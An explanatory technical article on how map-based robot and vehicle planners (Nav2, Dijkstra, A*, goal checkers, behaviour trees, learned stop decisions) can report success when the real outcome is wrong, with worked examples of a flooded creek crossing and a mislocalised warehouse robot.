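# How autonomous planners detect failures that their own success signal misses

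## How a map-based planner chooses a route

An autonomous vehicle or mobile robot that navigates by map stores a description of its surroundings and computes its position on that map. Its planner is the software that then works out a route from that position to a goal. Robotaxis, warehouse vehicles and delivery robots all have planners. So does the satellite navigation device in an ordinary car, though the driver does the steering.

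A planner also has to report how the trip is going, using only values it has computed itself. Each of these values is an *internal success signal*, such as a low route cost, a shrinking distance to the goal, or a flag that reads "goal reached". In Nav2, an open-source navigation package for robots, a program that sends the robot somewhere can receive the remaining distance during the drive and a true-or-false value for success at the end, according to Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*. The success value depends on a goal check, which by default accepts any computed position within 0.25 m of the goal and any heading within 0.25 radians, according to Nav2's *SimpleGoalChecker*.

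The *true outcome* is what happened in the world, judged by evidence independent of the planner's own values, such as the customer having the parcel. A *false success* occurs when the internal success signal is positive but the true outcome is wrong.

A delivery vehicle might have to cross a creek to get from its depot to a customer. One road takes 6 minutes and uses a low-water crossing, where the roadway runs through the stream bed, which is dry for most of the year but under water after heavy rain. The other road takes 9 minutes and uses a bridge. On a dry day, the crossing is the right choice. After a storm, taking it can mean losing the vehicle (flooded roads led to a robotaxi recall in 2026), but very little may change inside the planner between the two days.

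### The road graph and the search

*A Survey of Motion Planning and Control Techniques for Self-driving Urban Vehicles* (Paden, Čáp and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual representation of a road network as a directed graph. Nodes stand for places, edges stand for road segments with a direction of travel, and each edge has a number called its cost. The best route is the one with the lowest total cost. Cost can reflect distance or other factors. Nav2's *Route Server* documentation describes scoring functions for length, driving time, road class, and a fixed penalty written into the map file, and a developer can weight and combine them.

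The delivery vehicle's map needs only six nodes: the depot S, a junction W on the near bank, the crossing C, the bridge B, a junction E on the far bank, and the customer G. Edge weights are in minutes, and only the direction towards the customer matters here.

| Road segment | Cost |
|---|---|
| S to W | 1 |
| W to C | 2 |
| C to E | 2 |
| W to B | 3 |
| B to E | 4 |
| E to G | 1 |

The route by the crossing totals 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the route by the bridge totals 1 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 9. With only six nodes, anyone can see that the crossing is the better route. On a city map, a program needs a systematic way to find the best route, and the standard method is still the one Dijkstra (1959) set out in *A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs*.

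Dijkstra's algorithm divides the nodes into three groups: settled nodes, whose lowest total edge weight from the start is known; frontier nodes, which are one edge away from a settled node; and the rest. It repeats two steps until the goal is settled. First, for each unsettled neighbour of the node it has just settled, it records the total weight of the path through that node, unless it has already recorded a lower total for that neighbour. Then it settles the frontier node with the lowest recorded total.

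| Node settled | Cost from depot | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | W at 1 |
| W | 1 | C at 3, B at 4 |
| C | 3 | B at 4, E at 5 |
| B | 4 | E stays at 5 (by the bridge it would be 8) |
| E | 5 | G at 6 |
| G | 6 | search ends |

The planner finds the route S, W, C, E, G by starting at G and tracing back along the edge that gave each node its cost. No route to G has a lower cost, because the planner settles nodes in order of increasing cost and no edge has a negative cost. A path through a node still on the frontier therefore can't reach a settled node at a lower cost.

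The search spent a step on the bridge, though, which lies off to the side. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A* to avoid such steps. A* ranks each candidate node n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come from n to the goal. The algorithm always expands the open node with the smallest f, meaning that it computes the costs of that node's neighbours, and it stops when the node it picks is the goal. The theorem that made A* famous gives the condition: if h(n) is never greater than the true remaining cost, at any node, then the path that A* returns is a cheapest path. (The proof also needs every edge to cost at least some fixed positive amount, which roads satisfy.) For cities joined by roads, Hart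 and colleagues suggest the straight-line distance as the estimate, since no road can be shorter. In minutes, that becomes straight-line distance divided by the vehicle's top speed.

Suppose this gives 5 at S, 4 at W, 3 at B, 2 at C, 1 at E and 0 at G. The true remaining costs are 6, 5, 5, 3, 1 and 0, so the condition holds. From W, the search reaches C with f = 3 + 2 = 5 and B with f = 4 + 3 = 7. It expands C and finds E with f = 5 + 1 = 6, then expands E, finds G with f = 6 + 0 = 6, and stops. It never expands B, because any route over the bridge has a cost of at least 7, which is more than the 6 of the route it found. If h = 0 everywhere, the condition holds trivially, and A* ranks nodes by g alone, as Dijkstra's algorithm does.

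Raising the estimate at C from 2 to 7 breaks the condition, because the true value is 3. Then f(C) is 10, so the search goes to B at 7, to E at 9 and to G at 9, and returns the bridge route, missing the lower-cost route over the creek. The bridge route happens to be right after a storm, but a designer who wants the vehicle to avoid the creek should represent the danger in the edge costs. The estimate is meant only to order the search, and one inflated value removes the guarantee that the search will find the lowest-cost route.

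The choice of algorithm matters more on larger networks. Paden and colleagues call plain Dijkstra and A* impractical on road networks with millions of edges, and point to methods that process the whole network once beforehand and then return an optimal route across a continent in milliseconds. Nav2's developers see little need even for A*. In 1,000 trials with random starts and goals, their version of Dijkstra's algorithm took 0.232 ms on average for 10,000 nodes and about 44 ms for a million. The choice matters little to someone designing checks, because every exact method returns a path of the same cost from the same edge costs. But processing the network beforehand adds another place where information can be out of date, since a road closure has to reach the processed data as well as the map.

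### The flood that the map leaves out

Overnight rain covers the segment from C to E with a metre of water, but nobody updates the map, which still lists that segment at 2 minutes. Both algorithms repeat the steps above and return S, W, C, E, G at 6 minutes. The theorem of Hart and colleagues still holds, because it is about graphs. "Cheapest path found" is therefore true of the map, although the real route no longer leads to the customer. The vehicle's remaining distance also keeps shrinking on schedule as it rolls down into the water.

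Deleting the edge from C to E makes the same algorithm settle E at 8 by way of the bridge and G at 9, so the search itself is not at fault. Raising the edge's cost would also work. The rest of the crossing route costs 4 minutes, so the planner chooses the bridge once the wet segment costs more than 5. A penalty of 4 minutes is enough on an ordinary day, but if a traffic jam adds 4 minutes to the bridge route, that route costs 13, the penalised crossing costs 10, and the planner sends the vehicle back to the water. A long enough delay on the bridge route would defeat any finite penalty, whereas deleting the edge rules out the crossing regardless of traffic.

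Nav2's default route server scores edges by distance and by a second function that raises an edge's cost or closes the edge when another application requests it, for instance because another robot has reported a blocked aisle. Without such a request, a flooded edge keeps the cost it has on a dry day. An optional plugin, not in the default set, checks the next 5 m of the route for obstacles once a second and can trigger a new search, but it detects the water only if a sensor process has marked it as an obstacle. The 5 m range also suits small robots. It gives ten seconds' warning at 0.5 m/s, the top speed the software assumes by default when estimating driving times, but half a second at 10 m/s, a modest speed for a van.

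Other planners besides Nav2 work this way too. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) says that an autonomous vehicle's choice of roads depends on the destination, the current position, the user's preferences, and "a priori assumptions about road conditions and availability". Assuming that a creek is dry is an example of the last input.

### Route, behaviour, motion

Most systems place further layers of planning between the list of roads and the vehicle's controls, and each layer turns a coarse instruction from the one above into a finer one. The names vary (some authors call the choice of route "mission planning" or "path planning"), and Paden and colleagues concede that the boundaries are blurred, but the division of labour is fairly stable.

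The route layer finds the route with the lowest total edge cost and passes it down as a sequence of waypoints. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) calls this a static problem because the route layer runs independently of current traffic.

The behaviour layer takes the waypoints and chooses a manoeuvre, such as following the lane, changing lanes, yielding, or stopping at the line and waiting for a turn. Older designs follow fixed rules and do not, strictly speaking, optimise. Most teams in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars in a mock town, used a finite state machine, which is a fixed set of behaviours with rules for switching between them. Newer designs often use Markov decision processes, which choose the action with the best expected result when the outcome is uncertain, or a variant that handles situations the sensors can only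 partly observe, such as when a pedestrian's intention is unknown. The layer then passes down a motion specification, such as "turn right at this junction".

The motion layer computes the path or trajectory itself, metre by metre and moment by moment. Hu and colleagues write the problem as an optimisation over N steps:

minimise Σ Jᵢ(xᵢ, uᵢ) + J_N(x_N), where the sum runs from i = 1 to N − 1

Here xᵢ is the state of the vehicle at step i (position, heading, speed), uᵢ is the control applied (steering, acceleration), and J is a cost that penalises what the designer wants to avoid, such as jerky steering or lost time. Each state must follow from the previous one according to the vehicle's dynamics, states and controls must stay within limits, and every xᵢ must lie in the free space, the set of collision-free states. A feedback controller then follows the resulting trajectory by issuing steering,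 throttle and brake commands and correcting small deviations.

By the time the vehicle reaches the creek, the route layer has passed down a route that takes C and then E. The behaviour layer finds an empty road and selects lane following. The motion layer looks for a smooth trajectory through free space, and whether flat brown water counts as free space depends on the perception software. Each layer can succeed by its own measure while carrying out a decision that the layer above made with worse information. The lower layers can stop the vehicle, but the planner reconsiders the choice between creek and bridge only if something triggers a new route search.

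### Cost maps and no-entry zones

A road graph does not record potholes, loading bays or the pavement in front of a school. To represent the ground itself, planners use a cost map, a grid in which each cell has a number for how undesirable it is to cross. Nav2's *Environmental Representation* describes building this map in layers, with separate plugins writing data from laser scanners, radar, sonar or depth cameras into the same grid. The global planner searches the grid for a path, much as Dijkstra's algorithm searches the road graph, and the local controller samples the grid to choose the next movement.

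Each cell in the map holds a cost from 0 to 255. In Marder-Eppstein's file of constants, 0 is free space, 252 is the highest cost that does not count as an obstacle, 253 marks a cell so close to an obstacle that the robot's body would touch it, 254 is a lethal obstacle and 255 means that the map has no information about the cell. An inflation layer surrounds each obstacle with a cost that falls exponentially with distance, so the lowest-cost path keeps clear of walls. The layer extends 0.55 m by default, according to Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters*.

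All of that comes from things a sensor can detect, but a rule such as "do not drive through the flower market" has to come from somewhere else. Nav2 uses a keepout filter for such rules. An engineer copies the map image, paints the forbidden area black in a graphics editor and saves the result as a mask, which the filter lays over the cost map. Nav2's *Navigating with Keepout Zones* explains that, on the mask's own scale, 100 makes a cell forbidden, while values from 1 to 99 leave it open but undesirable. The higher the value, the sooner the planner will try to get the robot out. Forbidden and undesirable cells are the grid equivalents of the deleted and penalised edges described earlier.

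The documentation promises that the robot "will never enter" a forbidden zone. Several settings decide what this amounts to:

- In the default mode for reading the image, a cell comes out as forbidden, free or unknown, with nothing in between. An engineer who paints an area mid-grey to mean "avoid if possible" gets "unknown" unless the mode is changed as well.
- The filter can act on the global cost map, the local one, or both. On the global map alone it produces paths that go round the zone, but the local controller has no record of it. On the local map alone the robot stays out, while the planner may keep producing paths that lead straight through. Nav2 recommends both in most cases.
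- Some planners first test only the cell under the robot's centre. Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* warns that, without an added inflation layer, such a planner keeps the centre out of the zone and lets the edges of the robot overhang it.
- An optional setting covers the robot that already stands inside a zone. It rewrites the forbidden cells to 252, so that the planner can find a way out. A check that looks only for forbidden cells on the path will then find none, although the robot is in the middle of a forbidden area.

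The zone in the software is someone's drawing of the *restricted region*, the area that the vehicle must not enter under the written task, and the drawing can be in the wrong place. A mask may have a different origin and resolution from the main map, and an engineer has to enter these values correctly by hand. Nav2's cost map does not support rotation, so a mask drawn on a plan that is turned by a few degrees will not line up with the main map.

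Rules that depend on conditions are harder to encode in a mask than rules that depend only on location. If the operator's rule is "do not use the crossing when it is flooded", a fixed mask can either always block the crossing, which adds 3 minutes on every dry day, or always leave it open. Blocking it only during floods requires a process that detects or receives news of the flood and then changes the mask, so the rule's safety depends on that process.

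### The pose estimate

To use a graph, a cost map or a mask, a vehicle must know where it is on them. Its pose estimate, which is its computed position and heading, usually combines two kinds of measurement. Odometry adds up small movements measured by wheel sensors, inertial sensors or cameras. It changes smoothly, but its errors accumulate and the estimate drifts. A global method, such as satellite positioning or matching sensor readings against the map, corrects the drift. For an existing map, Nav2 provides a particle filter, which keeps many candidate poses at once. The filter moves each candidate by the odometry, scores it by how well the current sensor readings would fit the map from that pose, and keeps more copies of the poses that score well. The candidates gather where the fit is best, which may be the wrong corridor in a building with two identical ones. Errors in the estimate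 affect both the route search and the keepout zones. Nav2's route server starts its search at the graph nodes near the estimated position, and a keepout zone is defined in map coordinates, so an estimate that is 2 m off puts the zone 2 m from its intended place on the real floor.

### Planners that learn from data

Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 replaces hand-written rules with models trained on data. Hu and colleagues, who began with 13,583 papers and kept 641, divide the field into imitation learning (the model copies recorded driving), reinforcement learning (it improves by trial and error against a reward) and generative AI, which includes language models. End-to-end systems go furthest, using one trained network to turn sensor data into a trajectory or control commands without separate behaviour and motion planning.

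Learned planners are attractive because they are flexible. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) finds that rule-based path planning often adapts poorly to the variety of real roads, and Hu and colleagues report promising results for learned planners in rare situations. But learned planners have no table of edge costs or list of rules in which an engineer could look up why the vehicle acted as it did. Partly for that reason, according to Hu and colleagues, learned methods in the field are often limited to higher-level choices such as the manoeuvre, with a conventional planner underneath as a safeguard.

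Hu and colleagues note progress towards driving without high-definition maps, which record individual lanes. Without such a map, the vehicle has to detect the road markings and locate itself relative to them. However, they still assign the choice of a route across town to Dijkstra's algorithm, A* and the related D*, and describe the technology as mature and in commercial use. A driving model trained on enough examples of flooded roads might well brake at the edge of the creek. But if its waypoints come from a road graph, they will lead it there anyway, because the crossing's travel time in the graph is still 2 minutes.

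## How a planner decides that it has finished

A route search ends when the algorithm settles the goal node. The drive needs a separate stopping rule. Most mobile robots compare their computed position with the goal. Other planners assume an action worked once it has run, or leave the decision to a trained network.

### Distance and heading

In the Jazzy release of Nav2, the default goal check is short enough to write as one line. According to Nav2's *simple_goal_checker.cpp*, the robot has arrived when

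(x̂ − x_g)² + (ŷ − y_g)² ≤ 0.25² and |θ̂ − θ_g| ≤ 0.25

Here x̂, ŷ and θ̂ are the position and heading in the pose estimate, and x_g, y_g and θ_g are those of the goal. Distances are in metres and angles in radians (0.25 radians is about 14 degrees). The code measures the heading difference the short way round the circle.

The check ignores the robot's velocity, although the control loop passes it in, so a robot rolling through the goal counts the same as one standing on it. A stricter variant, StoppedGoalChecker, also requires the robot to have stopped. The formula also leaves out height, the cost map and any measure of uncertainty in the pose estimate. A looser variant, described in ROS's *Class PositionGoalChecker*, ignores heading as well, which would make it a poor choice for a robot that unloads from one side.

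Suppose a warehouse has identical parallel aisles 6 m apart, and the robot's particle filter has settled on the wrong one.

| | x (m) | y (m) | Heading (rad) | Distance to goal (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | |
| Pose estimate | 20.06 | 3.08 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Real pose | 20.00 | 9.00 | 0.05 | 6.00 |

The left side of the distance test is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, under the limit of 0.0625, and the heading is off by only 0.05. Both tests pass, so the planner wrongly concludes that the robot has arrived. With the robot's real position, the left side would be 36 and the distance test would fail. The heading test can't catch the error because the aisles run in the same direction.

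Tightening the tolerance doesn't help either. If e is the distance between the estimated and the real position, then

real distance to goal ≤ estimated distance to goal + e

and the goal check limits only the first term on the right. In the warehouse e is 5.92 m. A tolerance of 0.05 m would make the robot creep another 5 cm or so along the wrong aisle before declaring success.

The rest of the control loop relies on the same pose estimate. In Nav2's *controller_server.cpp*, the loop fetches the robot's pose once per cycle and uses it to update the plan and the goal, run the goal check and, if the check fails, compute the next velocity command. If the check passes, the program logs "Reached the goal!" and leaves the loop. Using a single pose is sound engineering, since two slightly different poses in one cycle could cause erratic commands. But it also means that comparing the loop's steps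 can't reveal an error in the pose. Detecting that error requires evidence that doesn't come from the pose estimate, such as a label on the shelf.

The "stateful" option, which is on by default, can also cause a false success. A robot often reaches the right position first and then turns on the spot to face the right way. During the turn, small corrections to the pose estimate can move it back outside the 0.25 m circle, and without the option the robot would have to return to the circle. With the option on, the check records that the position test has passed and then tests only the heading until a reset. Suppose that during the turn the particle filter identifies the aisle the robot is actually in and moves the estimate by 6 m. Unless a reset occurs, the Jazzy check still reports success once the heading is right, although the pose estimate now shows the robot in the wrong aisle.

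In the newer Lyrical release, Nav2's *simple_goal_checker.cpp* lets an engineer set a buffer around the tolerance. A robot whose estimated position leaves the buffer has to pass the position test again. The default buffer is zero, which switches the feature off.

A goal check can also fail when the pose estimate and the goal are both correct. Nav2's *Navigate through poses terminates pre-maturely when incidentally passing over final poses* describes such a case. A user gave a simulated TurtleBot, a small research robot, a list of waypoints to visit in order, and the last waypoint was close to the first. The robot reached the first waypoint and ended the mission. It was at its final position but had skipped almost all of the waypoints, because the formula above doesn't check which waypoints the robot has visited.

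The obvious fix is to measure how much of the path remains and accept the goal only when little is left. This requires knowing how far along the path the robot is. One developer proposed using the path point nearest to the robot, but a maintainer pointed out that on a looping path the nearest point may be the end of the path, which would cause the same error. The maintainer suggested remembering the last path point and searching only a limited stretch from there. Lyrical now skips the goal check while more than 1.0 m of the local plan remains. This fixes the waypoint tour but doesn't help the robot in the wrong aisle, because its remaining path, measured from its estimated position, is about 10 cm long.

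Nav2's newer *AdaptiveToleranceGoalChecker* can report success when a robot gets stuck just short of its goal. It accepts any robot within 0.10 m at once. Between 0.10 and 0.25 m, it accepts the robot if it has almost stopped, or has come no closer, for 15 control cycles (0.75 seconds at 20 cycles a second), or if it has crossed an imaginary finish line through the goal. If a pallet blocks the robot 0.2 m from its goal, the robot therefore reports success. This is no laxer than the simple check, which accepts 0.2 m immediately, but "goal reached" in the logs can also mean that the robot got stuck nearby and stopped trying to get closer.

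The tolerance in the settings file may also differ from the one in force. In an unconfirmed forum post, *Mobile Robot doesn't reach nav goal within goal tolerances in nav2*, JSLbotbuilder (2023) described a simulated robot that kept declaring success well outside a tolerance of 1 mm. The user queried the running program and found that it was using the default 0.25 m. The user blamed Nav2 for ignoring the file, but a misnamed setting is a more likely cause, since the file has "goal_checker_plugin" where Nav2's own example has "goal_checker_plugins". In either case the robot gave no warning, so a tester should read the tolerance from the running system.

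### Movement, time limits and the behaviour tree

A robot that never reaches its goal needs a rule for giving up. Nav2's *simple_progress_checker.cpp* checks whether the robot's estimated position has moved more than 0.5 m from a stored baseline. If it has, the program stores a new baseline and restarts the clock. If 10 seconds pass without that much movement, the check fails.

This code doesn't refer to the goal, so driving away from it counts as progress, and so does driving in circles more than half a metre across. The slowest speed that passes is 0.05 m/s. Because the check uses estimated positions, it can also pass a vehicle that isn't moving. If a van is stuck in mud with its wheels spinning, its odometry may record metres of travel, and each half metre resets the timer unless something corrects the estimate. However, a robot that correctly waits 11 seconds for people to pass fails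 the check.

Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker* counts a turn of 0.5 radians as progress too. This keeps it from failing a robot that needs a long time to turn in a tight space, but it also passes a robot that spins in place. Nav2's current development version lets a robot run without a progress check if none is configured.

The results of these checks go to a behaviour tree, the program that sequences a robot's actions. Each node of the tree runs an action, tests a condition or controls the nodes below it, and returns SUCCESS, FAILURE or RUNNING to the node above. There is no status for "cannot tell". According to Nav2's documentation, an action node returns SUCCESS if the program carrying out the action "believes the action has been completed correctly".

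In the warehouse, the control loop ends with "Reached the goal!", so the node that follows the path returns SUCCESS. That node is the last step of a sequence, so the sequence also returns SUCCESS. Above the sequence is a recovery node with two children: the main task and a fallback to try if the main task fails, such as clearing the cost map. Because the main task succeeded, the recovery node returns SUCCESS too, and the program that sent the robot receives the value "true". None of these levels adds any evidence to the original comparison of two positions.

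Failures get far more attention than successes. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* describes a default tree that replans once a second and has recovery actions, and the tree in Nav2's *Navigate Through Poses* retries the entire task six times before it reports failure. These measures suit the problems the designers had in mind, such as crowds and brief sensor faults, which tend to pass. But a false success triggers none of them. The control loop has error codes for an invalid path, a lack of progress and a missing coordinate transform, among others, but none for arriving at the wrong place.

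A designer can add a condition after the path-following step, such as one that compares a shelf label with the order and returns FAILURE if they differ, so that the tree retries. But if the pose estimate is still wrong, the goal check passes immediately, the label test fails again, and the robot uses up its retries without moving. To prevent this, the recovery branch would have to make the robot re-estimate its position.

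### Effects that a plan takes for granted

Some robots plan a sequence of symbolic actions before they plan their physical movements. A common format is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, in which an engineer describes each action by its preconditions and effects. For example, moving from aisle 3 to aisle 4 has the precondition that the robot is in aisle 3, and the effects that it is in aisle 4 and no longer in aisle 3. A planner chains actions until their combined effects achieve the goal, and a program called a validator can confirm that each action's preconditions hold at that point in the plan.

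All of this takes place in a file. A robot that carries out the plan has to decide, after each action, whether the effects have come about. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, give an unusually plain account of how their system does it. A language model proposes and repairs plans, a validator named VAL accepts or rejects them, and Nav2 turns each action into waypoints. The published pseudocode for one action has five steps:

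1. Test whether the preconditions hold in the system's record of the world, and report a failure if they don't.
2. Have Nav2 plan a route to the action's target.
3. Score the waypoints against limits on speed, clearance and similar quantities, which the system has learned from recorded driving or robot operation. Report a failure if the score is negative.
4. Send the waypoints to the robot.
5. Enter the action's effects, as the PDDL file lists them, in the record of the world.

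The last step copies "the robot is in aisle 4" from the file that listed this as the expected result. No step in between measures whether it is true, and the paper states that "no per-skill effect certification is performed". The planner then checks the next action's preconditions against that entry, so if the robot is actually in aisle 3, the plan continues from a false starting point and still passes its own tests.

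The full EvoPlan system has more safeguards than the five steps in the pseudocode. A monitor watches the robot's measured movement, and when Nav2 finds no route or a person comes too close, the system withdraws the failed step from its record and plans again. EvoPlan therefore handles failures that some component reports, but it gets no such report when Nav2 wrongly signals that the robot has arrived.

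The experiments show that a valid plan does not guarantee a finished task. In a simulated mission to find and inspect objects, the robot completed three of five trials, although VAL had accepted every plan. The failing trials in this mission and a simpler search mission contained 4 to 10 cases in which Nav2 abandoned a goal, so Nav2 itself signalled those failures. In another set of simulated runs, the robot covered all three of its target regions every time, yet in one run it stopped 0.55 m short of its final goal, more than twice Nav2's default tolerance. In a factory mission among walking pedestrians, the robot completed 100% of its route but hit a pedestrian. Nukapotula and colleagues were able to count that mission as a failure because the simulator records collisions.

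On a real robot in an office, the robot's poses were in the odometry frame while the map of regions was in the map frame, so the region labels in the event log could drift away from the robot's real location. Such a log can show "entered region 4" when the robot is still in region 3, and someone checking effects against it would be checking one unreliable record against another.

The inspection mission also has a better rule, under which an object counted as inspected only after the robot had driven to it and kept it in view for 5 seconds. Object detectors make mistakes too, but a camera image is at least evidence from outside the PDDL file.

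The goal itself can change before planning begins. If a task calls for something "heated" and the PDDL file has no such word, EvoPlan uses a language model to translate the word and rewrites the goal. On 134 household tasks in a text simulator with mismatched vocabulary, the system solved 98.5%, against 44.0% for a classical planner without the translation. But VAL then checks plans against the rewritten goal, so a wrong translation could yield a valid plan for a different task. In the experiment, the simulator independently checked whether the agent had completed the original task, so such plans did not count towards the 98.5%, but a planner used in an office would not have that check.

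### Learned stop decisions

A robot following spoken or written instructions such as "go past the kitchen and wait by the second door" often has no goal coordinates to compare with its position. Instead, a trained network processes camera images and chooses one action at a time, typically forward, left, right or stop, and choosing "stop" is the internal success signal.

Researchers did not always require a navigation agent to signal that it had finished. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson et al., 2018) argued that the agent itself must declare when it is done, and that the evaluator should judge it at that moment. Otherwise, an agent that passes the goal by chance gets credit for finding it.

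Two measures follow from this distinction. Let d(t) be the real distance to the goal at step t, T the last step, and r the radius around the goal within which the planner counts as having arrived, often 3 m in these benchmarks.

success rate = share of runs with d(T) ≤ r

oracle success rate = share of runs with d(t) ≤ r at any step t

The success rate also requires the agent to have chosen to stop. The oracle success rate instead assumes an imaginary helper that stops the agent at its closest point to the goal. Both measures use positions from the simulator, not the agent's own estimate, so they reflect the true outcome.

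Suppose an agent stops near the goal in 50 of 100 runs, passes near it but ends elsewhere in 12, and never gets near it in 38. Its success rate is 50%, and its oracle success rate, which also includes the runs that only passed near the goal, is 62%. The 12-point gap is the share of runs in which the agent reached the goal but failed to stop there. A large gap suggests that the stop decision needs work, while a small gap with low scores suggests that the navigation does.

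Each of the 50 unsuccessful runs may have ended because the agent chose to stop in the wrong place or because it ran out of steps, and only the first kind is a false success. If the agent chose to stop in 30 of them, then 30 of its 80 declarations of success were wrong, or 37.5%. If it chose to stop in all 50, half of its declarations were wrong. The success rate and the oracle success rate are the same in both cases, so the gap between them does not measure the rate of false success. Judging how far to trust the agent's decision to stop requires a third number, the share of declared stops that were outside the radius.

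Success rates alone can leave out a lot. Nukapotula and colleagues tested their learned safety limits on HA-VLN-CE, a simulated benchmark for following instructions among moving people. They used two navigation policies, a pretrained one called PointNav and a small network that imitates it, and ran 1,839 episodes for each setting. With the safety shield on, the system replaced any action that it predicted would break the limits near a person. The last column below is 100 minus the sum of the two published figures.

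| Policy | Shield | Success (%) | Ended in a collision (%) | Neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav | off | 58.7 | 38.1 | 3.2 |
| PointNav | on | 57.6 | 18.5 | 23.9 |
| Imitator | off | 32.1 | 30.1 | 37.8 |
| Imitator | on | 32.7 | 5.2 | 62.1 |

The shield prevented about half of PointNav's collisions, but the success rate hardly changed. The episodes that no longer ended in a collision moved into the last column instead, which grew from 3% to 24%. In those episodes the agent may have stopped too early, passed the goal or run out of steps. An oracle success rate would help to separate these cases, but the paper reports only the success rate. It defines success as reaching the goal without colliding with a person, and doesn't specify whether the agent had to stop there.

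In the same experiment, the shield could choose "stop" as the safest action when a person was close, and one version searched for sequences such as "stop, turn, forward", where "stop" means "wait". A system that also uses "stop" to signal arrival needs two separate commands, or a pause for a pedestrian could end the trip.

### What counts as a completed robotaxi trip

A robotaxi operator could apply any of these rules. The simplest is Nav2's, under which the trip is complete when the car has parked and its estimated position is within some distance of the drop-off point. This has the same weakness as in the warehouse example, and it needs a looser tolerance because a car often can't legally stop at the exact spot the passenger chose. A tolerance of 50 m may be reasonable along a quiet street, but it can put the passenger on the wrong side of a motorway.

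The operator could instead wait until the doors have opened and closed and the seats are empty. These signals don't depend on the pose estimate. They show that the passenger has left, but not that the passenger wanted to get out there. A person who climbs out of a car stranded at a flooded crossing produces the same door and seat readings as one who has arrived home.

Asking the passenger comes closest to measuring the true outcome. A button labelled "this is the right place" would give evidence independent of the car's map and position, at least from passengers who press it. Treating silence as a yes is weaker, because a passenger dropped two streets away may walk home without complaining. Even a sincere yes covers only the destination. The passenger may not know that the car drove through a closed work zone, so the operator would need to check the route separately.

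Robotaxi operators announce how many trips and miles their cars have driven, but none appears to publish its rule for counting a trip as complete. They also don't appear to publish how far the actual drop-off can be from the requested one, or how many completed trips they later reclassified after a complaint or review. Without this information, outsiders can't work out from the trip totals how often a robotaxi records a false success.

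## Why the success signal can miss a wrong outcome

The planner at the flooded creek and the robot in the wrong aisle both calculate correctly, but the numbers they use can be the same whether the outcome is right or wrong, so no calculation on those numbers can distinguish the two.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

A short proof makes this general. Let w be a world, meaning all the facts about one trip, and let T(w) be its true outcome, right or wrong. Let x(w) be everything the success signal receives in that world, including the map, the pose estimate, any sensor readings and any stored history. The signal is a function f of these inputs, so its value is f(x(w)).

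Claim: if x(w₁) = x(w₂) and T(w₁) ≠ T(w₂), then f gives a wrong answer in at least one of the two worlds.

Proof: the inputs are equal, so f(x(w₁)) = f(x(w₂)). The correct answers differ, so that single answer is wrong in w₁ or in w₂.

The proof holds for any function f, whether it is Nav2's one-line goal check or a large neural network. Filtering or re-weighting the inputs first doesn't help, because any processing followed by a decision is still a function of the same inputs. Distinguishing two worlds that produce the same inputs requires an additional input that differs between them, such as a water-depth reading at the creek or a shelf label in the warehouse.

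The input only has to be new to the success signal. For example, a warehouse robot may already have a camera that reads shelf labels for stock-taking, but the labels don't affect the goal check until an engineer connects them to it.

Adding randomness doesn't help either. If f reports success with probability p in one world, it does so with the same probability in the other. It then misses the bad outcome with probability p and raises a false alarm in the good world with probability 1 − p, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1.

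Most real sensors give somewhat different readings in the two worlds. Suppose a camera program detects water on 70% of flooded runs and 10% of dry ones. A monitor that stops the van at every detection misses 30% of the floods and gives false alarms on 10% of dry runs, so its two error rates add up to 0.4. No other rule based on that reading alone has a lower sum. In general, the lowest possible sum is 1 minus the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any set of readings. Here that is 1 − (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.4.

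When no reading distinguishes failure from success, a designer can still choose which mistake the planner makes. Suppose the creek floods on one day in 100 and the planner can't tell which. Crossing saves 3 minutes on each of the other 99 days, or about 300 minutes in total, so crossing is worthwhile only if driving into the water once is less bad than losing about 300 minutes. Losing a van is far worse than a five-hour delay, so the van should always take the bridge, which protects it even though the planner still can't detect floods.

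### Four causes and how to tell them apart

A designer who finds a false success has to know what caused it, since a sharper camera won't repair a badly chosen weight. Four causes call for different repairs:

- The danger has no term in the objective, the quantity that the planner minimises or maximises.
- The map is wrong or out of date.
- The pose estimate is wrong.
- Some component detects the danger, but other costs outweigh it or the detection never reaches the decision.

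The creek is a case of a wrong map and the warehouse a case of a wrong pose. NAVSIM, a benchmark that grades a planned four-second trajectory against recorded traffic, gives an example of a missing term. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, set out its formula, the PDM score:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC means the plan causes no collision, and DAC means it stays on the drivable area. Violating either can cut the whole score to zero. TTC means the plan keeps clear of imminent collisions, C is comfort and EP is progress. A plan to drive into a metre of water on a public road hits nothing and stays on the drivable area, so every term can be 1, giving a score of 100 out of 100. A plan that stops gently at the water's edge makes no progress and scores 7/12, or 58. A perfect camera wouldn't change either score, because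 the formula doesn't include water depth.

To find the cause of a particular failure, an engineer can replay the logged run and correct one input at a time, using facts from a later survey or inspection.

| Cause | Change made in the replay | What identifies the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing term | Describe the danger fully and correctly | The objective has no field for it |
| Wrong map | Correct the map, keep the pose estimate | The decision comes right, and no component had detected the danger |
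| Wrong pose | Substitute the real pose, keep the map | The decision comes right |
| Detected but outweighed | Raise the penalty or forbid the option | The danger was already in the cost, and the decision now comes right |
| Detected but not connected | Copy the detection into the cost | The danger was in a detector's log but not in the cost, and the decision now comes right |

The engineer can't tell from the replay alone whether the map was wrong or a sensor process had detected the water but wasn't connected to the road graph. Closing the flooded edge sends the van over the bridge in either case, so the engineer also has to check the logs for a process that marked the water in time. If one did, the engineer needs to connect it to the road graph. Otherwise, the vehicle needs a new sensor or faster updates on road closures.

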